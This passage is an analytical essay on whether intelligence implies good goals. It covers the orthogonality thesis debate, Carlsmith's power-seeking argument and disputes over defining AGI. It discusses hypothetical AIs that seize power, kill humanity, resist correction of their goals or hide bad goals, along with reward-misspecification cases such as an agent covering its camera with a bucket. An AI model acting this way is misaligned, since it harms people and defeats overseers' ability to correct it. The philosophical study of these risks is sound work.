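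They think both premises are true if we read them charitably, but that this requires reading "intelligence" in two ways. The singularity claim uses Bostrom's broad definition of superintelligence, a mind far better than ours in virtually every domain. Müller and Cannon call this *general intelligence*, and think it includes the ability to step back from a goal and ask whether it is worth having. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal and leaves the goal alone. They mark the difference with subscripts:

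- Superintelligent$_g$ AI is realistic, and humans would not be able to control it.
- Any level of intelligence$_i$ can go with any goal.
- So superintelligent$_{g,i}$ AI poses an existential risk.

The conclusion requires a single machine that is beyond our control and could have any goal. One premise describes a machine that is beyond our control and the other describes a machine that could have any goal, but neither establishes that these are the same machine.

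Müller and Cannon argue that even if a mind with general intelligence also has instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would apply only to that part of it. The rest of the mind may still reject some goals, as a driver may refuse to go to some of the towns that the car's engine could reach.

General intelligence in their sense requires a mind to be able to judge its goals, but doesn't by definition require it to judge them well. It is therefore not quite value-laden intelligence, which makes their objection more interesting than a complaint about the word. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) names their paper as an exception to the general lack of rigorous skeptical scholarship.

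### The soldier and the general

Defenders of the argument would have to repair it by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. Müller and Cannon try general intelligence first. The singularity claim is unaffected, but the orthogonality thesis becomes the claim that a mind able to question its goals could have any goal. They find this hard to believe. A man brought up to count grains of sand could one day ask why he was doing it, and stop. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent machine would be different has to choose among four explanations: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but wouldn't, it would reflect but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon say that all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

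But "sometimes" is too weak for their purpose, because the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a machine reconsidering its goals, and even improving them. It rules out only the claim that intelligence forces a machine to do so. Some people examine their lives for decades and end up with worse goals than they started with.

The other way to repair the argument is to use instrumental intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon grant that a superintelligent machine of this kind may be possible, but doubt that it would be an existential risk. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it isn't a threat because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has imagined a chess computer that does become dangerous. It works out that it would play better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and a guarantee of its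 own survival, and it may decide that killing everyone is the safest way to get them. Müller and Cannon point out that it can do this only by considering things outside the game. They think the ability to move between narrower and wider views of a problem is a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child uses the same ability when she loses on purpose because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game.

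They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may abandon one battle to win the war. A machine that could take over the world would have to resemble the general. This example may help their opponents, however, because the general thinks very flexibly, reconsidering everything except whether to win the war.

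For their last illustration, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo and list fourteen thoughts it might have. According to the usual argument, it could have four of them: that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing everybody would too. The ten it supposedly couldn't have include the thoughts that winning by better play is more honorable than winning by bribery, that killing everybody is bad, all else being equal, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. This division seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon, who ask why a machine clever enough to think of the bank robbery wouldn't also think about ethics.

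They also ask whether an extra assumption could save the argument. One is that every goal is as good as every other, so a machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They say that the people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption. Another is that the machine would see what was right without being motivated to do it. They accept that this could happen, but think the assumption would need its own defense.

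They conclude that there is so far no sound argument for existential risk from AI, but say they could well be wrong. They also admit that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. This concedes a lot, since most people who worry about the paperclip scenario are worried about a badly designed machine with enormous instrumental intelligence.

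### Judging a new goal by the old one

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied two months after the paper came out. His *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. This means only being good at achieving one's goals, and a machine that turns the world into paperclips does so by being extremely good at achieving its goal. Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees no reason to count any of it as more than instrumental.

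He then goes through the four explanations that Müller and Cannon rejected. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any thinking that humans can. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, since a machine's goal is what it acts to achieve. He is less sure whether it *would* reflect on its final goal. It would constantly reconsider its intermediate goals, as any good planner does, but how often it examined the final one might depend on its design. He mainly disagrees about the outcome of that reflection, because he thinks a machine that did examine its final goal would hardly ever change it.

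This is because the machine needs some standard for comparing two goals, and the only one it has is its present goal. Suppose the paperclip version of the wire factory's machine considers adopting the goal of the welfare version. It predicts that if it keeps its goal, it will choose plan A and make 10 units of paperclips. If it switches, it will choose plan C and make 1. It wants paperclips, so it doesn't switch. More generally, if $U$ measures success by the machine's present goal, it will change that goal only if

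$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep}]$$

The machine uses its present goal to evaluate both keeping that goal and switching to a new one, so it ignores any other way in which the new goal might be better. The welfare version resists switching just as strongly, because it expects 9 units of welfare if it keeps its goal and −5 if it switches to paperclips. Goal preservation therefore protects good goals as well as bad ones, so it matters a great deal which goal a machine has when it becomes able to resist correction.

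There are exceptions, because a machine can sometimes serve its final goal by giving it up. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer captured by a more powerful machine that can read its code and whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. The captor threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its own goal. In return, it offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, about the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer calculates that accepting would lead to more paperclips than refusing, and promptly agrees.

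The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't broaden its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximize paperclips. Its real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. The same answer could be given about any machine that changed its mind, which makes it less convincing. Häggström later admitted that the answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

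That assumption may be wrong for the machines people build. A woman who values her career, her friends and the truth can use some of these values to criticize the others, and after twenty years she may want things that would have surprised her at the start. A machine with a similar mixture of values might also change. Its final goals would probably depend on the mixture, and many different starting points might lead to the same few stable goals, not all of them necessarily good. Häggström considers a similar possibility, which Armstrong suggested to him. Developers would then need to give the machine starting values that would drift toward one of the better goals.

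### Thinking about a claim and accepting it

Häggström answers the puzzle about the Go machine by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A claim is weakly accessible if the machine can think about whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible, because a superintelligent machine can think about anything humans can. But intelligence doesn't make every claim easier to accept. A very intelligent machine could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but would be less likely than an unintelligent person to conclude that it is.

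The list includes the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games the machine wins, the claim is false, because the deaths don't change utility when the number of wins stays the same. If "utility" instead means pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings, the machine might conclude that killing everybody would reduce it, but learning that fact would not change its goal of winning at Go.

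This largely refutes the charge that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A purely instrumental reasoner could consider things beyond the Go board, plan a robbery, and study ethics to predict who would try to stop it. It would have every thought on the list and act on those that helped it win, so "intelligence" would mean the same thing in both premises.

Müller and Cannon could still say that no one will build such a reasoner, because a mind that learned to consider every problem from all sides would also come to question its goals. This is a serious possibility, but it is a claim about how minds develop, and so far their evidence comes only from humans.

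Häggström is less convincing when he suggests that human flexibility about goals is a symptom of confusion. He says a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin is one of the closest human approximations to the machine's single-mindedness. But many addicts wish they didn't want heroin, and it would be odd to count that wish as confusion.

### Would a superior mind discover what is right?

Häggström's reply treats words like "better" as relative to what the machine wants. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. If they are right, we might expect a machine that knew nearly everything to know those facts too. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. It adds that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow those truths whether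 or not its designers wanted it to.

Häggström accepts that this could defeat most of his argument, but only if three conditions hold. There must be moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must compel it to act accordingly. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is skeptical about it, but thinks it unreasonable to give it zero probability. Suppose there is a 40% chance that all three conditions hold, which would make AI perfectly safe, and that the risk of catastrophe is otherwise 20%. The overall risk is then 60% of 20%, or 12%, which is still far too high.

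The Tall Order also might not make AI safe for us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't wish to defend that view. Bostrom considers what would happen if morality required as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this would have reason to rearrange all available matter, including our brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to maximize pleasure. If the Tall Order held, we could propose this compromise, but the machine would have no reason to accept it unless the moral facts supported it.

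*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) is more confidently optimistic. Its author, a pseudonymous blogger, thinks moral realism is probably true and gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds. He returns to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He argues that a mind millions of times cleverer than any human would surely see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. He adds that a machine would need mathematics to conquer the world. Since mathematical truths aren't discovered by observation, he asks why a machine that could learn them would miss moral truths.

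Mathematical mistakes, however, usually lead to contradictions or practical failures, such as a bridge collapsing. The man who ignores future Tuesdays has consistent plans and correctly predicts how much the painful Tuesday will hurt. If he is making a mistake, no contradiction or failed prediction will expose it. A realist can answer that good reasoning does more than remove contradictions and sometimes lets us see directly that a thing is not worth wanting. That may be true, but the realist then has to explain why a machine would have this ability just because it was good at everything else.

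The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes the realist argument that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. It argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if there are moral facts, they tend to have true moral beliefs, and moral beliefs influence final goals. One commenter objected that the early steps describe tendencies, which might be weak and which other influences could oppose, while the conclusion is about what is likely.

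A little statistics supports the commenter. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and true moral beliefs is 0.6, and the correlation between true moral beliefs and good goals is also 0.6. If intelligence influences goals only through moral beliefs, its correlation with good goals is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. But intelligence might affect goals in other ways too, for example by making it easier to profit from wrongdoing. In that case the two correlations guarantee only that the third lies between

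$$0.36 - 0.64 = -0.28 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.36 + 0.64 = 1$$

So more intelligent agents could have worse goals on average, even though each link in the chain was fairly strong.

### The ethics professor who doesn't care

The weakest link is probably the one between moral beliefs and goals. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), accepts that a superintelligent machine might be better than anyone at answering moral questions. But like Bensinger's genie, it could know the right answers and not care about them. Much as Häggström does, Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will usually have no motive to adopt another goal.

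In a later summary of his paper, Dung describes the evidence that leads many people to think intelligence brings moral insight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Their intellects may have helped them see through Nazi ideology, but many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish, and the government had already dismissed them from their posts, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose the Nazis. Even a better example would show only that intelligence improves the moral judgment of creatures who already care about others.

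*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) discusses a view that would close the gap, *motivational internalism*, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right or wrong necessarily has at least minimal motivation to act on that judgment. Externalists think someone could make the judgment without having any such motivation. Even if internalism is true, the motivation might be only minimal, and a slight reluctance to kill people would do little to restrain a machine that had a strong motivation to kill them.

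Dung grants his opponents a strong version of internalism and argues that it still doesn't help them. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice about right and wrong but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a man could exist, but say he isn't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because he uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. They would have to say the same about a machine that said killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips. As Dung says, it "is not comforting" that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

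The professor also shows that this form of internalism makes moral knowledge harder for a machine to have. If a sincere moral judgment requires the right motivation, a machine without that motivation can't make one, however much ethics it has read. Realists who rely on internalism therefore can't assume that intelligence alone would produce sincere moral judgments.

The position also has fewer supporters than it may seem to. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the same people answered both questions, as few as 7% could hold both views. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the overlap smaller than if the views were unrelated.

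A better objection to the orthogonality thesis would be that a machine can't *learn* to be highly capable without acquiring decent goals along the way. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something similar, that learning to notice evidence and learning to notice what matters morally may depend on each other, so nobody could easily remove one without damaging the other. Dung replies that current training methods are evidence against this, because developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some video game programs, for example, have learned to go around in circles collecting points. But he leaves open whether developers would have as wide a choice of rewards when training a system to handle the range of difficult real-world tasks.

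Laypeople often assume that a smarter machine will be a more moral one. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. People inferred from a machine's intelligence that it would be both good at moral reasoning and motivated to act morally. But in two of the pilot studies, participants who read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased an AI's intelligence rated it as more dangerous as well as more moral.

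### The argument without the word "intelligence"

The argument for catastrophic risk can be stated without the word "intelligence". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, states it in six premises about "powerful and agentic" systems. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), such systems would have to outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They would also have to make and carry out plans based on a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what they could gain by having power over people.

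A shorter version might go like this:

- **Ability:** developers will build systems that can outmaneuver people.
- **Deployment:** they will put these systems to work without having verified the systems' goals.
- **Pursuit:** some of the systems will have goals that lead them to take power from people on a huge scale.
- **Failure to correct:** people won't stop them before the loss is permanent.

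Someone who thinks such a system wouldn't be truly intelligent can still accept every step of the argument. Müller and Cannon's question remains, but it is now about what the system would pursue, specifically whether a system that could outmaneuver people would also tend to reconsider a terrible goal.

If each claim has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%. Two people who accept the form of the argument could therefore differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of the danger.

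The claims need different kinds of evidence. The claim about ability concerns capability, so researchers can test it by giving systems hard tasks in which people try to stop them. Whether people could correct a failure depends on how closely they watch the systems and how quickly they could shut them down. Developers seem likely to deploy systems without verifying their goals unless verification methods improve. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts the overall argument but accepts that current systems are difficult to interpret and that a system with bad goals may have a reason to hide them. Unverified goals aren't necessarily bad, however. Most new colleagues turn out to be harmless, even though nobody has verified their goals.

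The claim about pursuit needs the most support. Its defenders usually argue that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that being useful isn't enough. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A catastrophe would require a system that values something so much, and people so little, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but no one would worry about it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that nobody has yet found a satisfactory general way to formalize the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power, or to argue for it formally.

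There is good evidence that systems sometimes acquire goals their developers didn't intend. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, when keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

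He informally tested GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, by telling it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up the research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The answer is evidence that the model understood what people would object to, but Dung's professor would have given the same answer. To learn whether a system would act on that understanding, researchers have to see what it does when it could do harm and benefit from doing so.

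## Is the disagreement only about words?

In 1907, William James described a man walking around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. James said that whether the man goes around the squirrel depends on what "go around" means. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he never gets behind its back. Once people see that they are using the phrase in these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

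The dispute over whether a dangerous machine could be intelligent may be only about words. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to find out in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely from a disagreement about what a word means. Other disputes are partly verbal, because the parties use a word differently and also disagree about the facts.

### Taking the word away

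Chalmers tests whether a dispute is only about words by forbidding the contested word and seeing whether the parties still disagree. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. Without the word "fish", he and a zoologist would have very little to argue about. But two neighbors who disagree about whether a man is a burglar could still disagree, without using that word, about whether he climbed in through the kitchen window.

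The leftover disagreement has to be part of the original one. Chalmers's rough criterion is that if reasonable people agreed to accept or reject the leftover claim, they would then agree about the original claim too. The neighbors may also disagree about what the window cost, but agreeing on the price wouldn't help them resolve their disagreement about the man.

When two sides define a word differently, Chalmers suggests replacing it with two new terms, marked with subscripts. Suppose one person defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can talk about freedom-1 and freedom-2 instead. They may find that they agree about how valuable each would be and how much moral responsibility goes with it, in which case they disagreed only about the word "freedom".

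The test can mislead if a language has no other words for the subject. If "good" were the only moral word in English, people who couldn't use it couldn't state their moral disagreements, though the disagreements would still be real. There are many other ways to describe what a machine does, so the test doesn't have this problem with "intelligence."

Yudkowsky (2008) had already given similar advice in *Taboo Your Words*, named after a party game in which players have to describe baseball without saying "bat" or "hit". In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Albert means vibrations in the air and Barry means an experience in somebody's mind, so they agree about what happens in the forest. Yudkowsky's rule is stricter than Chalmers's because it also rules out synonyms and newly invented words. People have to describe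 what they would observe and what goes on inside the thing. By this standard, labels with subscripts are only a halfway stage.

The essay, reproduced on Read the Sequences, also warns that people can seem to agree when they don't. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether we would have artificial intelligence within thirty years, and that they would congratulate one another on their consensus. But if they had to describe what they expected without using the term, they might find that they expected quite different things.

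In another post, *Disputing Definitions*, Yudkowsky calls arguing about definitions a "garden path" that people wouldn't take if they could see where it led. Each side thinks it is only defending the standard meaning against an opponent trying to sneak in a new one. He also objects to arguments that use a definition to prove something about the world. The second speaker in the 2012 LessWrong dialogue was following Yudkowsky's advice when he asked the first to forget the word.

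### Russell and Mitchell on the Munk Debates

Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated these issues in *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021), a Munk Debates podcast episode that preceded Mitchell's 2023 Munk debate. Russell argued for the motion, most of which appears in the title, and Mitchell argued against it.

Alex Flint, in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* (2021), reports that Russell and Mitchell spent much of the debate on the meaning of "intelligence". Mitchell described a machine that burns up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task. She said it would be a mistake to credit such a machine with superhuman intelligence, because it would lack common sense that even humans have. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to write down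 what we mean by "good" as a single objective.

Flint tried restating the disagreement without the word "intelligence". He concluded that Russell was talking about machines that can flexibly influence the future in service of many different goals, and Mitchell about machines that are friendly or helpful. He thinks English allows both uses. A corporation that pursues a rigid, short-sighted goal very effectively may not seem intelligent to us, but a dog that responds to its owner's moods may seem intelligent even though it has little effect on the future.

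We can use *intelligence-1* for instrumental intelligence and *intelligence-2* for the value-laden kind, which includes the common sense that Mitchell asks for. "Superintelligent-2 machines are safe" is then true by definition, or nearly so, if intelligence-2 requires enough good judgment. But somebody might still build a superintelligent-1 machine first, and a machine that was superintelligent only in that sense might leave nobody alive to build a superintelligent-2 machine.

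Flint also thinks that Russell and Mitchell had no real disagreement about powerful machines or their dangers, and that they should have debated whether systems with intelligence-1 but not intelligence-2 are an existential risk. This is a serious accusation against two careful people. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a philosophy paper, notes that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because they are accusing diligent people of arguing about nothing.

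Flint is right about the definitions but probably wrong that nothing else divided the two speakers. Mitchell had written in 2019 that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgment. If she meant intelligence-2, that is trivially true. But she added that she couldn't prove that general intelligence is inseparable from our apparent shortcomings, and a definition needs no proof. She seems to have been predicting that nobody will build a machine that copes with the whole range of situations that people cope with but lacks their common sense and social judgment. That prediction doesn't depend on the word "intelligence", and it rules out Russell's climate control system, which removes carbon dioxide by removing humanity.

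They also disagreed about timing. Mitchell said that superintelligence isn't a short-term existential risk because "we are far from reaching that stage", according to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, an American computer science body on whose council she sat. She also said that seven decades of research had shown AI to be much harder than people thought, and she thought surveillance, biased systems and untrustworthy products deserved more attention. Russell said that AI needs a new foundation and that nobody knows how long it will take to build one or how much time is left.

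Mitchell would have to change her mind on both of these points to accept the motion. If Russell persuaded her that someone could build a powerful machine without common sense, she could still reject the motion because she thought such a machine was centuries away. If he persuaded her that powerful machines were coming soon, she could still expect them to have good judgment. So the debate was partly about words, but it also involved at least two disagreements about machines.

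A commenter on Flint's post objected that Mitchell seemed to assume that an AI able to distinguish what people say from what they mean would also correct any difference between its goals and the ones its makers intended. Bensinger's genie understands people without caring what they want, so Flint's second sense combines two things that don't always occur together.

Mitchell's prediction could also be true without making people safe. A machine that was superb at biology and hacking could be very dangerous even if it was hopeless at comforting a friend. It wouldn't have general intelligence by anyone's definition, so her prediction wouldn't cover it.

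### The same test for people who worry

The worried side may also be winning by definition. In her Quanta Magazine essay, Mitchell quotes Russell's definition, under which an entity is intelligent, roughly, if it chooses actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives. She writes that anyone who defines intelligence this way, and who also believes that people could give a superintelligent machine any goal and that it would do anything to achieve it, will expect catastrophe, as Russell does. Her charge, put more bluntly than she puts it, is that the worriers define intelligence as the pursuit of goals and then assert that every advanced AI will pursue its goals relentlessly.

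The definition doesn't imply that, because it rates agents by how well they act on their objectives, not by how large those objectives are. A machine whose only objective is to give the tomatoes ten liters of water a day could be brilliant at it and still stop at ten liters. Of the beliefs Mitchell lists, only the one about what "intelligence" means is a definition. That people could insert any goal, and that the machine would do anything to achieve it, are claims about machines, and people who worry about AI have separate arguments for them. The sentence she quotes to sum up Russell's fear describes a "highly competent machine" whose owners can't fully specify what they want, and it doesn't contain the word "intelligent".

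Russell doesn't think every advanced AI has to pursue a fixed goal without limit, since he wants people to build a different kind. In the debate, he compared today's methods to the wish of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and turned his food and family to gold. His alternative is a machine that is unsure what people want and so has a reason to ask them.

The charge that the disagreement is only about words is fair against a looser argument. People sometimes call a system highly intelligent because it does well on difficult exams, recall that intelligence means achieving objectives, and conclude that the system has objectives and is pursuing them. The meaning of "intelligent" changes between the first step and the last. "Every superintelligent-1 machine pursues goals" is as empty as "every superintelligent-2 machine is safe", since neither helps predict what anyone will build.

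Companies are building machines that pursue goals, and they have a commercial reason to continue. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI designed its newest model to work directly inside software, not just to recommend what a person should do next. In a demonstration, it formatted a contract and built a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court. But this is weak evidence about whether these machines pursue goals relentlessly, since booking a tennis court has an obvious end.

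A machine can pursue the wrong goal without being relentless or even intelligent. Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into the furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalized it when its front bumper hit something, and it learned to drive backward all the time.

A sweeping version of the charge comes from the blog of Pebblebed, an investment firm. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* blames the confusion behind extreme worries about AI on a word that has no technical meaning, and favors the mathematical concept of *hardness* instead. Some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, have no known efficient solution, and most experts believe no machine, however clever, will find one. Pebblebed hopes that problems like these will limit what any AI can do.

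Nobody can prove theorems about what "smart" means, but the argument for catastrophic risk doesn't need the word, so a bad definition of it is not enough to refute the argument. The hard problems also offer less protection than the post suggests. Delivery companies can't always find the shortest route, but they find routes that are short enough. Likewise, a machine trying to outmaneuver people would only need better plans than theirs, and people face the same hard problems.

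### Why people keep fighting over it

The two senses are easy to separate. One reason people don't is that "intelligent" is a compliment. In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the philosopher Charles Stevenson described definitions that change what a familiar word refers to but keep its emotional force, in order to redirect people's attitudes. He imagined a community that admires "culture", meaning wide reading and acquaintance with the arts. Someone who cares more about imagination tells them that *true* culture is imaginative sensitivity. If they are persuaded, they still admire culture but admire different people for it.

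Stevenson noticed that "true" and "real" are common signs of a persuasive definition. The motion that Russell and Mitchell debated was about "true AI", and people who hold that a dangerous machine isn't intelligent usually say that it isn't *truly* intelligent. This wording encourages listeners to admire judgment and common sense as they already admire cleverness, which may well be good advice. It becomes misleading when listeners also feel safer about a machine because someone has declined to call it truly intelligent.

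An argument over a word can also have a practical purpose. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), discuss an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Two fans might agree about every race he ran and still argue, because each is proposing how people *should* use the word, and both care who gets on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. Chalmers likewise says that disputes about what counts as "torture" or "terrorism" can have grave consequences, because people treat an act differently once it has that label. This is so even though a philosopher could settle the disputes by distinguishing senses of the word. He adds that words also matter when a law or a contract uses them.

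"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as a human across the board. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a December 2024 press report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft instead defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Lawyers could have checked whether a system met that definition, even if a philosopher might find it absurd.

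Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that people can't define AGI without making value judgments. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. A definition of AGI also involves a view about which machines are worth building. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which ranks paid work above other kinds. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can go into an average American home and make coffee. Google DeepMind researchers left physical tasks out of their definition, so a machine could meet it without being able to make coffee.

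The charter's definition also leaves open how to measure "most" work. Suppose that an AI outperforms people at jobs that earn 55% of all wages but take only 40% of all working hours. It outperforms people at most economically valuable work if we measure work by wages but not if we measure it by hours, and we can't choose between these measures by experimenting on the AI.

What Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the *instrumentality thesis* is the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever goals an agent has. They think that this view encourages developers to build machines that can't question the goals they receive, and they would like people to consider machines that can dissent. This is a sensible reason to care about a definition, since researchers and their funders tend to build what they have said they are aiming for. (A machine that can dissent from bad goals can also dissent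 from good ones, so the proposal has dangers of its own.)

But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wrong to say that Bostrom's name for the instrumentality thesis is the orthogonality thesis. The instrumentality thesis is about what intelligence *is*, and most of it disappears if we stop using the word "intelligence". The orthogonality thesis survives, because we can still ask whether a machine could be superb at planning and have making paperclips as its only goal, and no definition can answer that question. In a footnote about whether AGI must think like a human, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves describe settling open empirical questions by definition as "bad epistemic practice".

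### One capacity or many

People who use the word may also disagree, without noticing, about what there is to measure. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views as ends of a spectrum. *Realists* think that intelligence is a single capacity that systems have in different degrees, so that we could in principle rank a crow, a chess program and a person. *Pluralists* think that there are many capacities, each suited to certain surroundings, and that ranking them makes no sense. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has walked, which works well on featureless sand. In a forest, an animal that remembers landmarks would do better, and pluralists see no further question about which of the two is more intelligent.

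The two groups can look at the same results and draw opposite conclusions. When larger language models improve at many tasks at once, realists see progress toward general intelligence. Pluralists see better pattern matching, and Mitchell, whom the paper counts among them, borrows a joke that such claims are like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. When a new ability seems to appear suddenly, pluralists suspect the scoring. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right to pass, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. If the digits are independent, its chance of passing goes from

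$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.1\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.7^{10} \approx 3\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

which looks like a leap even though the underlying skill improved evenly.

According to Oldenburg and colleagues, this difference also affects how people judge the risks. Realists mainly fear a superintelligent agent, look for alignment methods that would work for any system, and want to regulate models by their capabilities. Pluralists worry more about particular harms, such as biased decisions in criminal justice or lost jobs, and want separate rules for separate uses. Oldenburg and colleagues give the EU's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach, though the Act also has a rule for general-purpose models that treats capability itself as a sign of danger.

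This seems roughly right as a description of who tends to believe what, but the beliefs don't have to go together. A pluralist could be terrified of a machine that combined separate skills in hacking, persuasion and chemistry without thinking that those skills made up a single capacity. A realist could believe in one universal capacity and, like Mitchell's more hopeful readers, expect good judgment to come with it. If we stop using the word "intelligence", one question that remains is whether systems that are better at one task are usually better at others, and researchers can measure that correlation.

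### Has AGI arrived?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether this model qualifies. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, an Australian computing magazine, though he also said it was "sort of" here.

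Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. He had made the same claim in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Fortune (2026), Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since the post credited Nvidia's chips.

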